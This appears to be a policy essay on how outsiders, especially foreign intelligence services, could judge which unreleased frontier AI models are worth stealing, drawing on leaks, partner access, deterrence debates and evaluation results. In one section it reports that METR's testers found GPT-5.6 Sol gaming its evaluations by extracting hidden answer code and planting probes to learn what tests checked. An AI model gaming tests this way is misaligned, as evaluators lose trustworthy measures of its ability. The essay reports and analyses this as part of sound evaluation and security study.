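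Neither statement named a company, a model or the weakened algorithms, and people began guessing at once. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve one of the problems behind older encryption, or the NSA was worried about Anthropic's lattice result.

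The NSA's advice suggested that the lattice-based standards were not the problem. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the agency still recommended them, which would be odd if it feared that they were failing. An American official also told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published. The guidance allowed larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. This might mean that the weakness was partial, or the NSA may have been repeating old advice, since it had set the same minimum size years earlier.

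In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

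In less than a week, outsiders went from knowing that unnamed AI companies had found something to knowing that two named companies had each used unreleased models to find weaknesses in working encryption. Few capabilities would be more attractive to an intelligence service, because reading other countries' messages is one of its main jobs.

The statement still doesn't identify a model. The researchers were testing unreleased models at the time, but "recent months" is vague enough that one or more of those models could have gone on sale since. The companies probably withheld the dates partly because an outsider could use them to match each discovery to the models then in testing. They also didn't reveal how much of the work the researchers did themselves, how much computation it took, or whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

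If they did find the same ones, more than one model had the capability. A thief could then get it by stealing either company's model, and other developers might soon develop it on their own. The companies hinted at this when they noted that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

A service might also prefer to steal a laboratory's discovery rather than its model. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of thieves taking any code-breaking algorithms the laboratories discover. Such an algorithm might fit in a short document, and using it wouldn't require the data centre full of chips needed to run a frontier model. It would lose its value as people replaced the weak encryption, except against messages the service had already collected.

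The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) incorrectly reported that both companies had developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. Neither the agencies nor the companies had claimed that. An analyst who relied on such summaries would have concluded that the models could break encryption in practice, when the public evidence showed only a mathematical weakness of unknown practical use.

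### Risk reports and what the law requires

Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed. The reports explain what its models can do, what harm they might cause and how the company limits that harm. System cards normally accompany a release, but risk reports are published on a schedule, so they can also cover models that only the staff use.

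This makes risk reports one of the few regular public sources on internal deployment. But they are heavily filtered, as the differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report showed.

Lawmakers have made some reporting compulsory and divided it between the public and the authorities.

| Law | What developers publish | What they send to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
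| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data, and in some cases a summary of the safety report | Notice that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP; a full safety report before release; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months; reports of serious incidents |
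| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the European law.

A developer must send the European notice within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that it will. The notice can therefore come early, but the threshold is too low to single out any one model. The hypothetical run on 100,000 H100s described earlier would pass it after about three days. The European law also mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally.

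California's law comes closest to covering the models a foreign service would most want to steal. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The same companies must explain in their public frameworks how they protect the weights of unreleased models. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

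Under the Californian law, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A foreign service could therefore steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it to the state.

Under these laws, the public learns little about a particular model before its release. A foreign service can learn from published documents how a company sorts its models by danger, which helps it interpret a phrase like "cannot rule out". The details go to regulators in confidential reports, so the information is then held in more places. An office that receives summaries from every large developer can compare them, and so could a spy who read its files, whereas a source at one company sees only that company's models.

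### Disclosure and secrecy

The case for disclosure is strongest when many people have to act, because they can't prepare for a threat they don't know about. Moving the internet to new encryption involves banks, hospitals, software makers and the owners of old equipment, and no government can brief all of them in secret. The companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 100 other organizations warned that AI-enabled attacks would threaten hospitals and water plants (*Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, The Irish Times, 2026).

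Disclosure also lets people outside the company object. If OpenAI had kept Astra's rating to itself, its customers and most legislators wouldn't have known that it was developing a model it considered dangerous, and the companies would have decided alone how much risk everyone else should run.

Secrecy may not stop the most capable thieves either. If a developer stops publishing, a state with a source inside the company can still get most of the information, but hospitals and legislators without such a source lose nearly all of it. In their December statement, the companies cited a related argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

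However, not every state has a source inside every developer, and an announcement gives all of them the same lead without any effort on their part. China's security minister named American models in September, so foreign services are evidently paying attention. Rivals also learn from an announcement that something is possible. A mathematician who knows that a weakness exists will look for it longer and with more confidence than one who suspects there is nothing to find, and the same is true of a laboratory deciding how to use its chips.

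The objection is stronger because the Daily Sabah article on the two companies' weak defences appeared in the same week as the encryption warnings. Newspaper readers could therefore learn that both companies had models that were good at code-breaking and that neither company could reliably keep out a state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Both measures could slow the companies' research, so their defences are unlikely to improve quickly.

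Defenders and thieves need different facts, however. A bank has to know which encryption to replace, what to replace it with and how soon, but not which company found the weakness or what the model is called. A thief needs those last two details, along with some idea of how far ahead the model is.

The December statements show this distinction and its limits. On 2 December the agencies told defenders what to do without naming a company. This left some readers unsure whether the warning was about lattices, and anyone who thought it was had a reason to delay moving to lattice-based standards. The companies removed this doubt on 5 December by writing that the standards were unaffected, which defenders badly needed to know. They also wrote that unreleased models had made the discoveries, which helped defenders much less. The government could have issued the correction without that detail, though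 people might have found it less convincing than a signed statement from the discoverers.

Developers and governments have several options between silence and full publication. A developer can report to a government in confidence, as both companies did with the encryption findings. AI Frontiers argues for extending CAISI's tests to earlier stages of development, so that officials learn about internal models sooner. Officials can then act on the information, but they may be slow or mistaken, and the public has to trust them.

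A developer can also give defenders the model before everyone else, as the August letter asked. AI Frontiers calls the months between a model's internal use and its release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Each defender given access also learns what the model can do, but doesn't need to hold its weights.

Security researchers commonly delay publishing the details of software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw first. Encryption takes far longer to replace. Matishak and Martin report that American agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to new encryption and until 2035 to finish. The companies would have to protect their methods for years, while other laboratories' models get better at finding the same weaknesses.

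A shorter delay would be enough for the models themselves. A developer could announce that a model has reached a dangerous level and hold back the scores until release, much as OpenAI did in the first weeks of August. It could also confirm the level without naming the model, or let a government make the announcement for several companies at once. Each option would make the announcement less useful to a thief choosing between two models, with almost no harm to hospitals and banks.

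Confidential arrangements also depend on the discretion of the people who take part. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote after the government's warning: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." The agencies had just called the threat neither immediate nor widespread. Although Prince gave no details, the public could now tell that someone who had heard more than they had was worried.

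## What leaks and partner access show

Matthew Prince revealed only that someone had briefed him. The public has learned much more about particular models from leaks and outside testers, sometimes before the developer planned to say anything.

### The Mythos draft

In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files from its blog where anyone could read them. Most were minor items such as banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the find on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced the model. The files may have been open for some time before the report, so a foreign service could have read the draft earlier.

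Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it had trained such a model and that a few early customers were testing it. It also said the files didn't involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). The leak therefore exposed what Anthropic planned to say about Mythos, but nothing that would help anyone run it.

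Readers can check the draft against two later documents. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) on 7 April, when it announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June.

| Claim in the draft | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Mythos is larger and more capable than Opus, until then Anthropic's top range | The system card reports a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks |
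| It is far ahead of every other model in cybersecurity | Epoch AI found a large lead in exploiting known flaws, but an unclear one in finding new flaws |
| It is expensive to run | Anthropic set a price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written |
| Organizations that defend software will get it first | About 50 organizations had access in early April |

Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. On the combined score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes the model as a step up. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other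 model had done.

The model's skill at finding new flaws is harder to judge. At 21 notable organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the rise may be due to people searching harder. The startup AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

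The price suggests the draft was also right about running costs. Mythos is priced at $125 per million tokens, 25 times RAND's upper estimate of the cost of running a model of GPT-4's generation. The price includes profit, so the true ratio of running costs is probably smaller, but a thief with few chips would still get less work out of Mythos than out of an ordinary model.

The draft was accurate largely because Anthropic meant to publish it within weeks, and customers could then compare it with the model. It is therefore the same kind of evidence as an executive's statement. If Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Behemoth had leaked early, it would have looked just as impressive.

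The plan to hold the model back was probably more informative than the superlatives, because it meant giving up revenue. But even withholding a model can mislead, as OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 shows.

Days later, Anthropic made another mistake and leaked the source code of Claude Code, a program through which people use its models. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported the leak on 31 March. A competitor could learn from the code how Anthropic builds its products, but little about how good an unreleased model is.

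### The OpenAI forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The Star also ran the article, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

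Conversations like these could be better evidence than a launch draft, because researchers talking among themselves have less reason to exaggerate and they discuss what isn't working. However, a reader would get only fragments of a long argument and would need to know the field well to interpret them. Outsiders can't judge how accurate the stolen material was because nobody has published it. The Times's sources didn't say whether the material concerned GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

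OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack in April 2023 but didn't inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. If they were wrong about him, a foreign state knew more about OpenAI's work than the American government did. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about America's internal models than the country's own national security leaders do.

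The public heard about the breach 15 months after OpenAI's staff did. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the news could not have helped anyone spot either model early.

### Models under code names

Developers sometimes let the public try an unreleased model without saying whose it is. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, but for an unreleased model it may give only a code name.

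In late April 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared there. Many users thought it was at least as good as the best models on sale and guessed that OpenAI had made it. About two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4o, and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that the company had tested a version of it on the site under a similar name. The users were right about the maker and roughly right about the quality, although some had expected GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

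The site turns votes into ratings. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a user prefers model A is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means users prefer the better model 64% of the time. One person would need about 100 direct comparisons to detect it, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss. For a lead of 20 points, they would need about 2,400. The site also chooses which models a user sees, so they might wait a long time for the one they wanted.

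Most votes concern short questions, so they can reveal that a model writes or reasons unusually well, but not whether it can break into a network or work alone for days.

A code name may not belong to a model that the developer intends to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. Testing so many variants also makes the top-rated one look better than it is. If all 27 were equally good and their ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

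Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick shows how far a tested version can differ from the released one. In April 2025, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on the site. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

### What partners learn

Partners can test a model on their own hard problems, which gives them better evidence than a few anonymous votes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners for Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced it.

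From 7 April the public could read the scores in the system card, but the partners knew how the model performed on their own software. Epoch collected some of their later reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although it discovered no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noted that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Palo Alto also claimed that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

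The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, were less impressed. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Several AI tools had reportedly examined curl's code before, so there may have been little left to find. His account is still a useful check on that of Palo Alto, which sells protection against the attacks these models make easier.

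A country with a serious AI programme would most want to know whether Mythos would speed up AI research, but partners could tell an outsider much less about this because Anthropic's terms restricted them to cybersecurity. Anthropic's own staff used the model more widely, and the company concluded that Mythos did not compress two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

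Partners may also have tested a different version from the one that matters. Epoch distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that partners received in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, so someone who saw only its results could honestly have reported that Mythos did not stand out.

OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra differently. It started with a limited set of organizations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. Only the testers with full access could see what the model did when it didn't refuse.

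### How the circle of informed people grows

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February. Government organizations and other outside groups tested the model before the April announcement. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Free Press Journal reported that the countries included India, Japan and Germany. This brought the total to about 200 organizations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations to eventually need the most advanced defensive tools.

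David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, estimated in April that thousands of people across the first group of companies probably had access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that a leak "was bound to happen."

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that 50 organizations each let 50 people use a model, and that each person has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something important in a given month. The chance that at least one of the 2,500 does so is

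$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2500} \approx 22\%$$

With 200 organizations and 10,000 people, the risk rises to about 63%. These numbers are invented, and people in the same company may share careless habits, but the risk clearly grows with the size of the programme.

Knowledge of a model also spreads to people who never use it. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Mythos that its technical employees could read the passages it had removed from the report's public version, and that some outside reviewers would see them too.

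Developers can limit what each person learns, since a partner's engineer doesn't need to know the model's biology scores or when the next model is due. Anthropic also required organizations to meet its security requirements before adding them in June, and declined to name them.

### Unauthorized users

On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a small group had been using Mythos without permission since the day of the announcement. Its members used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

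Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The company doesn't appear to have published its findings since. The live demonstration makes it likely that the group had access. Its source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but the public evidence for that is much weaker.

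The group could ask Mythos questions but didn't get its weights. It may not have learned much about the model's strengths. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, which older models could already do.

Lindner concluded that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. The worry is reasonable, but the incident doesn't prove it, because the group included somebody who already worked with one of Anthropic's suppliers, and a foreign state might not have such a person.

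### Early evidence and good evidence

| Evidence | Timing | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-named public test | About two weeks before release for GPT-4o | That a model exists and answers short questions well | The developer may discard that version |
| Leaked launch draft | 12 days before the announcement for Mythos | What the developer claims and plans | The developer chose the words |
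| Stolen staff discussions | At any stage | What researchers think of their work, including its problems | Fragments that only an expert can interpret |
| Partners' use | Several weeks before the announcement for Mythos | What the model does on real tasks | It covers one version and the permitted tasks |

The partners' evidence on Mythos was the best and among the earliest, but at first only the partners had it. The public had to wait for their reports and for newer benchmarks hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch published its review on 11 June, 11 weeks after the leak. A service that relied on public evidence could have identified Mythos in March as probably worth stealing, but could not have made a good estimate of its lead until June.

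### Planted and exaggerated leaks

A leak can be good publicity. Sam Altman, who runs a competitor, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". A developer could also leak a false draft to draw thieves towards a mediocre model, as the CIA is said to have done by supplying the Soviets with doctored goods.

The Mythos leak was probably an accident. The draft was among thousands of worthless files, along with details of a private retreat for chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The leak embarrassed a company that was about to ask others to trust it with their security, and the leak of Claude Code's source code soon made this worse.

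Even so, a genuine document can contain exaggerated claims. Anthropic's confirmation showed that the draft was real and that the model existed, but the company was still the only source for how good the model was. The AI Security Institute's tests and curl's disappointing results are more useful for judging its ability, because neither the institute nor curl's maintainers were trying to sell Mythos.

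Leaking false information would be risky for a developer, since customers, investors and regulators read the same leaks as spies. A false draft might fool a foreign service for a few weeks, but it could also lead people to buy shares because of a model that didn't exist. A developer could more safely plant false information inside its own network, where only an intruder would see it. A service that stole a forum discussion would then have to check it against another source, as the Soviets could when both Fuchs and Hall gave them the design of the plutonium bomb.

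## How accurate an outside assessment can be

An intelligence service that checks its sources against each other will make fewer mistakes, but experts disagree about how many it would still make. Most of their debate is about whether the United States and China can follow each other's AI progress well enough to know when to sabotage it. A thief choosing a model would need much of the same information.

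### Can states watch each other's progress?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival become the only country with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expected that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival getting close, perhaps by hacking into its training runs and in the worst case by destroying its data centres. They thought this threat would deter each side from racing ahead, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

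MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most AI companies guard their information poorly. Hendrycks most wants to deter fully automated research, in which thousands of AI systems would design their successors without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes his view that this would probably take months and be "discernible".

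Jason Ross Arnold raised four objections in AI Frontiers. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. Progress may also come in spurts, so a company could make and use a breakthrough before its rivals understood it. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, many of them at several sites, and a foreign service would struggle to watch them all. Finally, watching requires espionage, which can cause a crisis, partly because a spy who can measure a rival's work can also steal it.

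MIRI's criticism starts from the red line, the point at which a state would carry out its threat. Rivals have to be able to tell when somebody crosses it, but AI speeds up research gradually, so the crossing has no clear date. General progress also makes the crossing harder to identify, since a model trained to program better also gets better at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend that. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a finished model later with more training and better tools. A foreign government faces the same uncertainty with much less access to the models.

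Defenders of MAIM hope that threats of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It suggests setting the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, both of which outsiders can monitor.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates doubts he raised earlier at RAND with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They found it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI reliable enough to justify starting a war. They feared that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and misread what it saw. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so there may be no decisive moment for a spy to detect.

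An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts identifying an exceptional model with detecting the first Soviet atomic test. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviets had a bomb until they saw more evidence. Training a model leaves no such dust, so an analyst who identified an exceptional one would have less evidence to show a doubtful superior.

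Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but argue that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They add that, under most projections, states would have months or years to react once research becomes fully automated. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has used one to shut down the American power grid.

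This is a reasonable defence of deterrence, but it amounts to conceding most of what the critics said about observation. A vague threat can work even if the state making it can't observe its rival well, as long as the rival fears being caught.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes the best case that China would have an accurate view of American AI projects. China has capable spies and strong reasons to use them, and the projects probably can't keep them out. But Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore have accurate reports about an American model and still fail to understand its importance.

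### What a thief needs to know

A saboteur needs less information than a thief, who has to pick a particular model. A saboteur can damage a data centre without knowing which model is inside, and if he destroys a mediocre model along with an excellent one, he has still slowed his rival down. Arnold's objection about chips and data centres is more serious for theft than for sabotage, because the buildings are at least the right target for a saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state may see a rival's project clearly and still be unable to judge how dangerous the AI is, and this problem is also more serious for theft.

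The missing red line matters much less, because a thief only has to rank the models he might take. He doesn't have to announce a threshold or convince anyone that somebody has crossed it. Gradual improvement is no obstacle if he can tell which model has improved most. The argument that red lines can be vague doesn't help him, since he doesn't need a red line.

A source who can report a model's real test results may work near the people who hold its weights, so a service may need the same source to assess the model and to steal it. Each request for more information risks exposing that source. A service that is saving its access to steal one model can therefore lose that access while checking that it has chosen the right one.

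The consequences of a mistake also depend on whether the service plans sabotage or theft. A service that attacks a data centre because it has mistaken an ordinary model for an exceptional one could start a war. A service that steals the model after the same mistake wastes its access but still gets a fairly good model. It can therefore reasonably steal a model on evidence that would be far too weak to justify an attack.

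Theft and sabotage can also substitute for each other. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing weights is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Delaney writes that a country that expects to keep stealing its rival's weights has less reason to attack, although a shortage of chips could keep it behind even with the same models. If they are right, a state that doubts it can recognize the important models has one more reason to consider sabotage.

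### How indicators add up

An invented example shows how much a service could learn by combining weak evidence. Suppose that one frontier model in ten is exceptional. An indicator, say a report that a developer's staff have begun using a new model for nearly all their programming, appears for 80% of exceptional models and 20% of the rest. When the report appears, the chance that the model is exceptional rises from 10% to

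$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20} \approx 31\%$$

The result is probably lower than most people would guess. Ordinary models are so much more common that together they produce more of these reports, even though each one is less likely to produce one.

Suppose a second indicator of equal strength then appears, such as praise from a partner who has tested the model on its own software. If the two are independent, the chance becomes

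$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80^2}{0.10 \times 0.80^2 + 0.90 \times 0.20^2} = 64\%$$

Two indicators are independent here if, once we know whether a model is exceptional, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. A second newspaper story that rewrites the first depends entirely on it, so the chance that the model is exceptional stays at 31%.

Many cases fall in between, because people in a small industry talk to each other. If the second report has an even chance of being a copy of the first and is otherwise independent, the two together give a probability of only 40%, compared with the 64% an analyst would reach by treating them as separate sources.

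Missing evidence counts as well. If the analyst looked properly for the first indicator and didn't find it, the chance would fall from 10% to about 3%. But this holds only if he could have seen the indicator had it been there, so the absence of rumours means very little when only 20 people know about the model.

A service also has to decide how much evidence to demand. The table compares four rules for making this decision, applied to 1,000 hypothetical models, 100 of them exceptional, assuming the indicators are independent and equally strong.

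| The service singles out a model when it sees | Exceptional models found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 | Chance that a model it singles out is exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of two indicators | 96 | 324 | 23% |
| One particular indicator | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Both of two indicators | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| All of three indicators | 51 | 7 | 88% |

With three indicators, the service has few false alarms but misses nearly half of the exceptional models. A thief with only one chance would probably accept the misses, because he needs only one good model. A government trying to avoid a surprise would prefer the first rule, even though it would have to investigate many false alarms.

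The real figures would be harder to find than the example suggests. If only one model in 50 is exceptional, the chance that a model with both indicators is exceptional falls from 64% to about 25%. The right share to use depends on what the thief counts as exceptional. Nobody has measured how often each indicator appears, and the history is too short to measure this well. Even if an indicator had appeared for four of the five exceptional models known so far, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 28% to over 99%.

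The arithmetic still helps an analyst avoid being carried away by enthusiasm. It makes it easier to notice when ten favorable articles all rely on one executive, or when two indicators have a common cause, as Behemoth's size and Zuckerberg's praise for it probably did.

### Testers who couldn't agree on a number

Even people with excellent access to a model can be unsure how good it is. For its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the finished model, a second version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. A foreign service without a source inside the company could not expect similar access.

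METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid small attacks in its draft solutions to find out what the final tests would check.

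METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose to over 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, but that removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The highest estimate is therefore about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same experiment. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. A spy who obtained one of these numbers without the explanation could sincerely report that the model was ordinary or that it was the most important target.

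METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared. That is probably right, but relying on the trend is riskier when looking for an exceptional model, since such a model would depart from it.

How to score the cheating also depends on what the model is for. A company that wants reliable software has good reason to count an answer obtained by cheating as a failure, while an intelligence service that wants a hacking tool might value a model that finds hidden files and exploits a badly protected test.

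METR's estimates were uncertain for reasons other than cheating. It estimated that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. With a range that wide, METR might be unable to tell which of two models was better even if their time horizons differed by a factor of two.

### Forecasters and DeepSeek

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

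Forecasters underestimated the field as a whole. An analyst who did the same would dismiss true reports as hype and so tend to miss exceptional models. Simply believing more reports wouldn't fix this, because the forecasters' error doesn't show which developer's next model will be exceptional.

The best-known failure of outside assessment involved DeepSeek-R1. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them, according to a Cipher Brief article quoted by AI Frontiers. The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence agencies had done some initial research but hadn't warned anyone about what DeepSeek had achieved.

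The inference is plausible, but officials' surprise is weak evidence about what the agencies knew. Officials don't read everything they receive, and an agency that had warned them might be unable to say so in public.

DeepSeek had disclosed much of its work before the market reacted. It showed a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and published the underlying model, V3, with a detailed technical paper in December. It released R1 on 20 January 2025. Investors did not panic until a week later, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in a day. By then, anybody could have downloaded the model and tested it.

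Interpreting the evidence was at least as much of a problem as getting access to it. Many Western observers assumed that a company with relatively few advanced chips couldn't come close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, and they paid too little attention to evidence that it could.

### How well intelligence analysts predict

Intelligence analysts have a good record on more familiar questions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian assessment unit made over about six years.

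The analysts usually gave a probability above 50% to events that later happened and below 50% to events that didn't. Their probabilities were also realistic. Mandel explains in Policy Options that about 75% of the events they gave a 75% chance occurred. Their main fault was underconfidence, since they were right more often than their probabilities implied.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that collected 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013 of them, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well because they mostly answered easy questions. They did just as well on the key judgements in their reports as on the rest.

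But the analysts were answering a different kind of question. One forecast Mandel cites in Policy Options was that two countries were very unlikely to decide on an offensive war in the next six months. Such a question has a deadline, after which everybody can see whether the analyst was right. Analysts also have centuries of wars and alliances to compare it with.

An analyst assessing an unreleased model has to estimate how good it already is, and may never learn whether the estimate was right if the developer doesn't release it. The history of frontier models covers only a few years, and the signs of a good model have changed in that time, as GPT-5 showed when it beat the larger GPT-4.5. The analyst is also looking for a model that departs from the pattern, whereas an expert on the Middle East can usually do well by expecting next month to resemble this one.

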